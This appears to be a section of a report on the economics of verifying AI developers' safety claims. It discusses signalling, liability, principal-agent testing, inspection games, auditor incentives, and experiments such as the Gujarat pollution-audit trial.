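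Even then, no disclosure rule can reveal attacks that every developer's tests miss.

Selective disclosure can also discredit warnings of danger. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two competing laboratories each have a private system that warns of AI risks. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival, which may suspect a trick to slow it down. One main result is a "hysteresis trap", in which the laboratories demand too much evidence of risk before acting because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated action. The other is that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by selecting its own to make a danger look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it for itself.

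Suppose a test raises an alarm 60% of the time if a danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A single alarm is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. But a laboratory that runs ten independent tests and shows its rival one alarm would have at least one to show 65% of the time even if there were no danger. Being shown an alarm is then only about 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. A developer that tests its filter ten times and publishes the best result weakens its evidence in the same way, so a relying party should always ask how many tests the developer ran.

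### Signals that cost something

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can't observe how able a job applicant is. If able people find education easier, a degree can signal ability even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people find one too hard to get. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, it wouldn't signal ability.

A delayed release often fails this condition. Suppose that a reputation for strong safeguards is worth 60 to a developer and each month of delay costs it 10, whether its safeguards are strong or weak. A five-month delay is then worthwhile for both kinds of developer and a seven-month delay for neither, so no length of delay separates them. Delay can become informative if outside testers use the time to look for flaws, because developers with weak safeguards then have more to lose, but most of the information comes from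 the testing.

Accepting liability works better. Suppose a developer promises to pay 200 if its safeguards fail, and strong safeguards fail 5% of the time while weak ones fail 50% of the time. The promise costs a developer with strong safeguards 10 on average and one with weak safeguards 100. If making the promise gains a developer 60, only the one with strong safeguards will make it. The same holds for any promised payment between 120 and 1,200.

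But a developer can only act on the failure rate it expects. If its safeguards are weak but it sincerely believes they fail 5% of the time, it also expects the promise to cost 10, and accepts. It would make the same choice as a strong developer at every sum, so raising the sum can't reveal that its safeguards are weak. A careful developer that knows its filter is hard to test might even decline, and so look worse than a careless one.

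A developer's acceptance of liability can still help a relying party that learns nothing from it. If the developer would reimburse 50 of the 90 that a failure costs, the marketplace's acceptance threshold would fall from 0.90 to 0.80, and the honest attestation, at 0.82, would meet it. This works only if the developer can pay and the money reaches the people harmed, and payment cannot undo a biological attack.

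### Approval rules that keep weak applicants away

A regulator can also design its approval process so that weak developers choose not to apply. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) recounts that Tetenov proposed in 2016 basing a test's strictness on its cost to the applicant and the value of approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a more general theory, with drug approval as the main example.

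In their example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to get back $5 million (5% of $100 million), which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects $50 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. In general, applicants who know they don't qualify stay out if the false-pass rate multiplied by the value of approval is below the cost of applying. A false-pass rate of 0.5% would keep them out even if approval were worth $1 billion.

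Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of American drug regulation in which the trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials makes it unprofitable to submit a placebo that would earn $10 billion if approved, but a placebo that would earn $100 billion is still profitable to submit. If one success in two trials were enough, submitting the $10 billion placebo would bring an average profit of $444 million. The false-pass rates for AI safeguards in the last section were far higher than the rates in any of these drug examples. A test that passes half of the safeguards it should fail deters dishonest developers only if applying costs more than half of what approval is worth.

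More generally, the regulator can grant partial approval, in the form of a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the evidence. This deters everyone who knows that their product fails, provided that a failing product's licence is worth no more, on average, than the cost of applying. A suitable licence is that cost multiplied by what statisticians call an e-value, a non-negative score that averages at most 1 when the product fails. Bates and colleagues prove that these licences, and no others, give the best worst-case result for a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of applicants.

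For example, suppose that an application costs 10, and that 90% of working filters and 20% of failing ones survive red-teaming. The regulator could offer a licence worth 45 if the filter survives and 1.25 if it doesn't. A developer with a failing filter would receive 10 on average, just covering the cost of applying, while one with a working filter would receive about 40.6.

A developer could try to exploit such a scheme by testing repeatedly and stopping after a lucky run. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to prevent this with a running evidence score. A failing product's score has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10, a one-in-fifty chance of ever reaching 50, and so on. The regulator can promise a reward at each milestone, provided that the rewards divided by their evidence levels add up to no more than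 the cost of applying. If that cost is 10, it could offer 50 at an evidence level of 10 and another 250 at a level of 50. This closely resembles staged access, with the developer getting a larger market at each milestone.

Hossain and colleagues let applicants choose the size of their own trial. Those who know that their product is below standard choose the smallest trial the regulator permits, since luck matters more in a small trial. Willingness to face a large trial is therefore some evidence of quality. A developer that wrongly believes its product meets the standard would also volunteer for a large trial, but that trial would be more likely than a small one to expose the mistake.

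### Applicants who are mistaken

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes applicants know the quality of their own product, and that drug companies seldom do. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its safeguards work. Applying costs 10, approval is worth 100, and the test passes 90% of working safeguards and 5% of failing ones. The expected value of applying, before the cost, is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5, or 73. Since this exceeds 10, the developer will apply even if its safeguards don't actually work.

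*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) derives how much doubt an applicant can have and still apply. With these numbers, the formula gives (90 − 10)/(90 − 5), or 94%, so a developer that is 90% sure its safeguards fail would still find it worthwhile to apply. The table shows how this changes if applying costs 34.

| Developer's confidence that its safeguards work | Expected return from applying | If applying costs 10 | If applying costs 34 |
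|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 10% | 13.5 | Applies | Stays out |
| 40% | 39 | Applies | Applies |
| 80% | 73 | Applies | Applies |

Shi and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that an approved product fails. At a cost of 10, the limit is 47%, which is far too high for the marketplace. Raising the cost to 34 lowers the limit to just under 10%. However, the limit holds only if applicants' beliefs are accurate on average. Higher fees would also drive away some developers whose safeguards work.

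Suppose instead that all 300 failing developers from the last section are sincerely 80% sure of their safeguards, and all apply. A test with a false-pass rate of 5% approves 15 of them, and one with a rate of 50% approves 150. If 90% of the 700 working developers also pass the second test, an approved developer has working safeguards with a probability of only 0.81. With that test, a fee of 60 would deter developers who knew their safeguards failed, but these 300 would still apply because they would expect to gain 82 before the fee. Since the incentives don't deter them, the relying party depends entirely on the test's accuracy.

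Regulators can at least get developers to reveal the doubts they do have. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), neither side knows the product's true quality, and the regulator offers a menu of contracts at different prices. Suppose a developer can pay 10 for a licence worth 100 or 40 for one worth 150, with the same test as before. The expensive licence is better only for developers that are more than about 65% sure of themselves, so the regulator can infer something about a developer's confidence from its choice. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) similarly lets an applicant start from any belief about its product and gather evidence in stages. But a developer that is wrongly confident would still choose the expensive licence.

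Singh and colleagues apply this approach to AI regulation. Their condition about mixtures, described in the last section, comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which uses sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. The condition requires the possible patterns of test results from non-compliant models to form a credal set, which is a closed set that contains every mixture of its members.

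In one simulation of this problem, a regulator banned three patterns of results. In each pattern, a different one of the three outcomes had a probability of 30% and the other two had 35%. A provider that switched at random among the three banned models produced each outcome a third of the time. A regulator that compared the evidence with each banned pattern separately granted this provider a licence, while one that also tested against mixtures of the patterns did not. Banning the mixtures prevents this evasion, but it can also deny a licence to a compliant provider whose model happens to produce the same results.

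Another experiment compared two image classifiers that had to identify birds without relying on the background. The compliant model's licence grew to its cap of 250, while the other model's licence never recovered the entry fee of 15. This shows that licence values can distinguish the two models, but not that the second provider would have chosen not to enter.

### Liability and commercial interest

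One could object that developers already have enough to lose without a special scheme. A developer whose filter fails badly may face lawsuits, lose customers and struggle to find insurance. Bates and colleagues concede that their calculations leave out lawsuits, liability and reputational damage. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that most companies are risk-averse, which makes them less willing to gamble on a weak product.

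This objection is strong, partly because liability also affects developers that merely have doubts about their safeguards. Suppose that a listing is worth 100 to a developer and that a failure would cost it 600. If the developer is 80% sure that its filter works, its expected loss from failure is 120, which is more than the listing is worth, so it would rather not list the model. With a perfect test of the filter, it would list the model only if the filter worked, and would gain 80 on average. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 80 for the test. Liability can thus overcome strategic ignorance, as long as courts don't accept ignorance as an excuse.

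Commercial interest is best at keeping a developer truthful when customers can see the failures themselves. A company whose chatbot insults shoppers will quickly hear about it, so the chatbot's developer has good reason to be truthful about how often this happens. That incentive is weaker for a biology filter, because the victims of a failure are mostly not customers and the attack may never be traced to the model.

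The largest harms could also exceed anything a developer can pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, each counting only its own half of the loss from a catastrophe. Both therefore deploy too early, sometimes even when the expected outcome is negative. The paper finds that making each player liable for the full loss would prevent races with a negative expected outcome. It argues that liability would deter players in advance even though nobody could enforce it after an existential catastrophe. But a developer that expected never to pay would have much less reason to hold back.

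Even when liability is fully enforceable, its effect depends on what the developer believes. A developer that is wrongly 99% sure its filter works would give up a listing worth 100 only if a failure would cost it more than 10,000.

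## Inspection, penalties and reputation

A penalty does little to deter a developer if nobody finds out that its safeguards failed. A biology filter can fail without anyone noticing, so a regulator who wants to punish failures usually has to look for them. Audits cost money, and a developer that expects few of them may be tempted to neglect its safeguards. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to comply and the other decides whether to check.

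### The inspection game

Suppose a developer attests that its staff review every alert from its biology filter. Each month the developer can enforce the safeguard by paying the reviewers, or shirk by leaving the alerts unread, which saves it 4. A regulator can audit the developer that month at a cost of 3. An audit always exposes shirking. The developer then pays a penalty of 20, and catching the failure is worth 30 to the regulator. Each side chooses without knowing what the other will do.

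| | Regulator audits | Regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer enforces | Developer 0, regulator −3 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Developer shirks | Developer −16, regulator 27 | Developer 4, regulator 0 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. If the regulator always audited, the developer would always enforce its safeguards, and the audits would find nothing. If the regulator then stopped auditing, the developer would shirk, and audits would become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone) is for both sides to choose at random.

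If the regulator audits with probability q, shirking earns the developer 4 − 20q on average, while enforcing earns 0. The two are equal when q is 4/20, or 0.2. If the developer shirks with probability f, an audit is worth 30f − 3 to the regulator, which is zero when f is 3/30, or 0.1. So the regulator audits one month in five and the developer shirks one month in ten. In 8% of months, the developer shirks and the regulator does not audit.

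### The paradox of penalties

Now suppose the penalty doubles to 40. The audit probability halves to 4/40, or 0.1, but the failure rate is still 3/30, because the penalty doesn't appear in that fraction. With fewer audits, the share of months in which the developer shirks without being caught rises from 8% to 9%.

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) proved the general result using drivers who decide whether to speed and police who decide whether to enforce the limit. A higher fine makes drivers slow down at first. The police then have less reason to patrol, and drivers speed up again until the old rate of speeding returns. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as part of nature, like the chance of rain. He expected the same result in regulated industries, with larger fines reducing inspections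 and leaving firms' behaviour unchanged.

On this account, the way to reduce violations is to change the inspector's costs and rewards. If better tools cut the cost of an audit from 3 to 1.5, the developer's failure rate would fall to 5%.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to training language models. One model solves programming problems and a second decides whether to flag the solutions as wrong. Stronger penalties for errors can weaken the second model's incentive to check, so a controller keeps adjusting both models' rewards. This method reduced hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52%. A regulator could similarly adjust what it pays auditors as an AI company's compliance improves, though a company may not respond to incentives as a model in training does.

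Tsebelis's evidence for the paradox was weak. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. A small deterrent effect that was hard to measure could also produce inconclusive data. Economists have since tested the inspection game in laboratories.

### When larger penalties do work

The paradox depends heavily on the regulator being unable to commit to an audit rate in advance. Suppose a law obliges it to audit a random 21% of developers every month, whatever it expects to find. Shirking then earns 4 − 4.2, or −0.2, so a developer that knows the rule always enforces its safeguards. Larger penalties are useful again because they reduce the number of audits needed to secure compliance. With a penalty of 40, auditing 11% of developers would be enough.

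In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call it leadership when the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Tsebelis thought that moving first would make no difference, because police who saw everybody obeying the law would want to enforce it less. This is a good objection if the police can abandon the strategy they announced. A regulator whose audits never find anything may well come under pressure to cut them, so its audit budget would need legal protection.

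Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study a regulator that checks whether AI companies remove people's data from trained models on request. They prove that the regulator gets better value from its audits if it discloses its policy in advance, and in their experiments the company does better too. But *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that committing to a policy in advance isn't always in the enforcer's interest, since an enforcer that waits can match its effort to the violations it sees.

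A regulator may also run out of audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods to cover. The inspector can secure compliance by committing to a strategy, but von Stengel notes that this works only while inspections remain. If a regulator can carry out only three audits a year and has used them all by August, a developer that knows this can dismiss its reviewers in September.

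The paradox also assumes that the regulator gains nothing from a larger penalty. If the extra 20 went into the regulator's budget, catching a failure would be worth 50 to it instead of 30, and the failure rate would fall to 6%. But the regulator would then have a financial motive to find fault with developers that had done nothing wrong.

Other objections concern the form of the game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues that the players should meet repeatedly rather than once. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaces the two calculating players with limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. Chance eventually leads either everyone or no one to commit crimes. The crime-free outcome is more likely when penalties are high or only slightly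 larger than the gain from crime, and least likely when they are in between. If citizens vastly outnumber inspectors, the size of the penalty stops mattering. It is unclear which case best fits AI, where both developers and qualified auditors are few.

### Developers who cannot enforce

All these versions of the game treat compliance as a choice. Suppose instead that some developers can't make their safeguards work whatever they do, and that the regulator can't tell in advance which ones. An audit is still worth 30 times the total failure rate, minus 3. As long as incapable developers make up less than 10% of all developers, the others shirk just often enough to bring the total failure rate up to 10%.

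As a result, if training cut the share of incapable developers from 8% to 4%, shirking among capable developers would rise from about 2% to about 6%, and the total failure rate would stay the same.

If more than 10% of developers are incapable of enforcing their safeguards, an audit is worthwhile even if nobody shirks. At 30%, for example, it is worth 30 × 0.3 − 3, or 6. The regulator therefore audits every developer every time. Shirking always leads to a penalty, so developers stop shirking, and the remaining failures all come from developers that would have enforced their safeguards if they could.

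| Share of developers who cannot enforce | Audit probability | Shirking among the rest | Total failure rate | Effect of doubling the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Half as many audits, same failure rate |
| 4% | 20% | 6.25% | 10% | Half as many audits, same failure rate |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% | None on audits or failures |

No penalty can deter these remaining failures, but the regulator can still use audits to decide whose access to restrict and who needs help. A heavy penalty could make the audits less informative, because a sincere developer that discovers a leak in its filter would have more reason to hide it from the auditor.

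The calculation assumes that audits detect shirking and incapacity equally well. An auditor can easily check whether a developer employs reviewers, but may find it much harder to tell whether their work stops determined attackers. If audits caught every shirker but only 30% of the failures due to incapacity, auditing everyone would be worthwhile only if incapable developers made up more than a third of the total.

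### The debate on treaty compliance

Scholars of international law have long disagreed about whether states break treaties by choice or because they can't help it. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states often break treaties without having calculated that doing so is in their interest. They assume that states tend to comply, partly because constantly recalculating their interests takes a lot of resources and because bureaucracies normally follow rules. They call this an assumption because they think nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Critics summarise this view as attributing breaches to ambiguous treaties, limited capacity, and social or economic changes outside a state's control. The recommended remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

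Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance looks good because most treaties ask for little that states wouldn't have done anyway. They compare this to a school board member who cuts rehearsals, counts the orchestra's mistakes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary, when the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

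Downs and colleagues argue that more demanding agreements need stronger punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

If Chayes and Chayes are right about AI developers, a relying party should ask whether a developer has the staff, tools and clear instructions to do what it attests. When a safeguard fails, the relying party should find out why and limit access while the developer fixes it. If Downs and colleagues are right, the relying party should ask what the developer would give up by keeping its promise. A perfect record of publishing model cards is then poor evidence that the developer would pause a profitable model.

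More auditing could also help a regulator distinguish shirking from incapacity. If the regulator audited every developer for a few months, shirking should stop, and most remaining failures would probably come from incapacity. The regulator might need to repeat the audits, because a developer that finds a promise easy to keep today could be tempted to break it when a competitor releases a stronger model.

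Chayes and Chayes also distinguish compliance from effectiveness. They note that members of the International Whaling Convention fully complied with its quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. A developer could likewise follow its safety framework perfectly and still cause harm if the framework's requirements were too weak.

### Audits that depend on the report

A regulator can save money by deciding whether to audit a developer based on what the developer states. Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers a lender that can check a borrower's earnings only at a cost. The borrower has a reason to understate its earnings but not to overstate them. The lender therefore asks for a fixed repayment and checks the accounts only if the borrower says it can't pay.

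AI developers are tempted to overstate their safeguards, so a regulator should check claims that the safeguards are strong. It could audit every developer that claims to be ready for full access and offer those that admit doubts a small trial without an audit. A developer with strong safeguards would gain nothing by pretending to have doubts. If 400 of 1,000 developers chose the trial, the regulator would need 600 audits instead of 1,000.

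Unlike the borrower in Townsend's model, who knows what it earned, a developer may be wrong about how strong its safeguards are. A developer that wrongly thinks its safeguards are strong would ask for full access and face an audit, which is what the regulator wants. But one that has some doubts and still underestimates its problems would enter the trial without an audit, so the trial has to be small enough that such mistakes would be tolerable.

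### Reputation for honesty

A relying party that deals with the same developer for years can also judge it by its record. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson studied an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. The firm loses money by fighting a newcomer, but fighting early may scare off others. Even a small chance that the firm is the kind that always fights can make this worthwhile, as long as many possible competitors remain. Near the end of the series, the firm has less reason to protect its reputation and becomes more likely to give in.

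Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) applies similar reasoning to a decision-maker who relies on an adviser that may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy can gain by telling the truth for some time, so that the decision-maker still trusts it when a lie would be most profitable.

Suppose honest reports cost an opportunistic developer 4 a month, and after a year of them it can gain 200 by lying about a much more powerful model. It spends 48 on its reputation and makes a profit of 152. If 10% of developers are opportunists and every opportunist reports honestly for the year, a clean record doesn't help identify them, so the relying party should still put the chance that it is dealing with one at 10%.

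The relying party benefits from a year of honest reports. To encourage more of them, it can make sure that no single lie would gain the developer more than it would lose if the relationship ended. If future business is worth 60 to the developer, the relying party shouldn't grant access that the developer could exploit for 200 based on reputation alone. It should verify the developer's safety claim separately, or widen access in smaller steps. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent for a developer that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects its next model to put it so far ahead that it will no longer need its old partners.

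### Reputation for ability

A reputation for ability is harder to fake, because a developer that is unable to enforce its safeguards can't do so for a year just by choosing to. However, it may have built its record on easy cases, such as customers who never asked about biology.

The earlier formula for clean tests also applies to a developer's record of clean deployments. If n independent deployments each fail with probability h, the chance that none fails is (1 − h)^n. That chance falls to 5% when h is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of 300 clean deployments therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. To support a limit of 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 clean deployments.

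But this applies only if somebody would have noticed any failures. If people notice one failure in ten, then 300 deployments without a reported failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%. A relying party should therefore ask how the developer looks for failures before asking how many it has found, because a developer that stopped reading its alerts could also report none.

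Even a record that captures every failure may be too short to rule out a disaster. A failure rate of 1% would mean about three failures in the next 300 deployments, which may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers but not if they help someone build a biological weapon. If granting access brings a benefit of 10 and a failure does 9,990 in harm, the acceptance threshold is 0.999. The relying party would then need 3,000 clean deployments rather than 300, and those deployments would have to face attackers as capable as the ones it fears.

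The record may also come mostly from an older product. Suppose that 280 of the 300 clean deployments used last year's model and only 20 used the new one. Those 20 alone support a limit of about 14%. Some of the older evidence may still apply, especially if the same staff review the alerts, but the new model's refusals could behave quite differently. The developer's record is therefore least informative just after a release, when relying parties have to decide whether to grant access.

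### Who pays the auditor

The company that needs a certificate often pays the auditor for it, so the auditor may have interests of its own, which the discussion so far has left out. Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier that can measure a seller's quality perfectly and chooses both its fee and how much to reveal. In this model, a certifier without competitors earns most by revealing only that the seller meets a minimum standard.

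The three grades of developer in the last section, whose safeguards work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.50, illustrate this. Suppose the marketplace assumes that any developer without a certificate is in the weakest grade. A certifier could then certify all three grades without revealing which is which, and the marketplace would estimate each developer's probability at the average, 0.70. Even a weak developer would pay up to the value of raising the marketplace's estimate from 0.50 to 0.70. Every developer would therefore hold a genuine certificate, but the marketplace would know no more than before.

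Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, provided they stick to their announced policies. If developers can shop around for a lenient auditor, competition may make audits worse. Economists later tested this concern with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Having the government pay doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which the government can't tell good auditors from poor ones. A good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but spends 1 unit more than a poor one, which catches none. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how safe to be. Auditors and companies both tend to copy peers who earn more.

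If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, companies learn to be safe only when they face a good auditor. The good auditor then has nobody to catch and takes a loss, while a poor auditor loses nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing in good methods, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor by default and taking the money back if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. With a payment of 1.2, a good auditor faced with such adaptable companies ends up with 0.2 and a poor one with nothing. In simulations, many auditors then choose to be good, and many more companies behave safely. But where companies are unsafe regardless of the auditor, even good auditors miss a lot and lose much of their pay, so they have little reason to keep investing. The benefits are also smaller with about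 10 AI companies in the market instead of 50.

Bounties might work better against incapacity than against deliberate failures, because a developer that can't enforce its safeguards can't fix them when a good auditor arrives. If 30% of developers were incapable, a good auditor would catch a failure in 18% of its audits, and a bounty above about 5.6 would cover the auditor's extra cost. This again assumes that the auditor detects such failures as easily as deliberate ones.

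Taking payments back works only if the government eventually learns what the auditor missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would have to monitor AI incidents closely. If a biology filter failed and nobody traced the harm to it, the auditor who approved it would keep the full payment.

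## Experiments on self-reports and paid auditors

The models in the last two sections predict how developers, auditors and relying parties would behave if they reasoned well about each other. Experiments show how people behave in practice, though most have studied factories, taxpayers and students rather than AI developers. The most useful experiment concerns auditors paid by the companies they audit.

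### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant in this study chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

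*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in that half and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers secretly back-checked a sample of them too near the end of the trial.

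Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks found levels above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have invented passing readings that were high enough to look real.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system were false reports of compliance. The reforms reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Back-checks found that 44% of readings at the unreformed plants were over the limit. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, they must also have passed about 65% of those over it. The same calculation for the reformed plants gives about 14%. Under the old system, a pass was therefore about 1.5 times as likely for a reading within the limit as for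 one over it. Under the new system, it was about 7 times as likely. The cloud marketplace in the earlier example needed evidence with a ratio of at least 3.9, so a pass from an auditor under the old system would not have been enough.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the reformed system. This is similar to the overall result, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did it more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

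About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Plants just above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. If a regulator of AI would respond only to a disaster, honest audits might do little to improve safeguards that are inadequate but not disastrous.

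The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few unreformed plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The researchers argue against capping because other readings from the same plants were also very high.

### Which reforms mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or higher pay. They offer some evidence on the bonus for accuracy, which began a year after the rest. When it began, pollution readings in the audit reports jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the first year. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors working under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Neither comparison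 was randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The researchers think the reforms depend on each other. Auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. An AI regulator that set up a central fund but let developers choose their auditors would therefore be relying on a reform this trial didn't test.

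Back-checks would also be harder to do well for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions and get roughly the right answer even if the first team lied. But two red teams that test a biology filter may miss the same attacks, and a bonus for agreeing with the back-check would then reward the auditor for missing them.

The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

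### Danish taxpayers

A relying party might not need an auditor if it could get the same information from someone with no reason to lie. Denmark's tax authority can do this for most income, because employers and banks report wages and interest to it directly. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and found that tax returns left out less than 1% of the income that a third party had also reported, but around 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported, such as profits from self-employment.

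Kleven and colleagues wanted to know whether Danes pay their taxes because they are unwilling to cheat or because they are unable to. If conscience were the main reason, people should have been about as honest about income they report themselves as about income that third parties report. The following year, the tax authority also sent randomly selected taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared. The researchers conclude that evasion in Denmark is low mainly because most people have little opportunity to cheat.

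This is strong evidence, but the researchers randomized only the audits and letters. They couldn't randomize which income third parties reported, and people who are more willing to cheat may prefer self-employment. The audits also missed some hidden income, so the true gap in evasion between self-reported and third-party-reported income could be larger.

For AI, the result is a reason to prefer evidence that the developer doesn't control. A cloud provider that runs a model on its own servers could record whether the biology filter was switched on for each request, so the developer would gain little by lying about it. But these records would not show whether the filter stopped the dangerous requests, and perhaps neither company would know.

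"Unable" in the paper's title means unable to cheat. A taxpayer who wants to comply usually can, by reporting the right number. An AI developer, by contrast, can easily claim that its filter works but may be unable to make it work.

### Withholding bad news

Developers can also mislead by leaving results out, although in theory unraveling should prevent this if the relying party knows the developer has the results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this prediction in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess.

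If both sides reasoned perfectly, senders would reveal everything above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence and guessed too high. Senders' stated beliefs about these guesses were accurate on average, and senders who expected higher guesses withheld more.

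How much such a mistake hurts the receiver depends on which numbers senders withhold. If they withheld every 1 and 2 and revealed the rest, the average hidden number would be 1.5, but a receiver who drew no conclusion from the silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers.

Receivers did better when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers had been. A marketplace seldom learns which results a developer left out of a model card, so its staff have another reason to count missing results as bad rather than trust their impression of each developer.

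Requiring disclosure may not be enough. In *Complex Disclosure*, a later experiment by the same three economists, senders had to report the truth but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. A developer that has to publish a poor result could likewise hide it in a long document. A relying party can protect itself by specifying the form of the answer, for example the percentage of a named set of attacks that succeeded.

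In both experiments, the receiver knew that the sender had seen the number. Relying parties may find a developer's silence even harder to interpret, because the developer may never have run the test.

### Higher penalties

Tsebelis's paradox, in which higher penalties reduce inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged, has not held up well in laboratory experiments. In Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), some participants could steal from others while inspectors decided whether to pay to check on them. When punishment was more severe, inspectors checked less often, as Tsebelis predicted. But participants also stole less, contrary to his theory.

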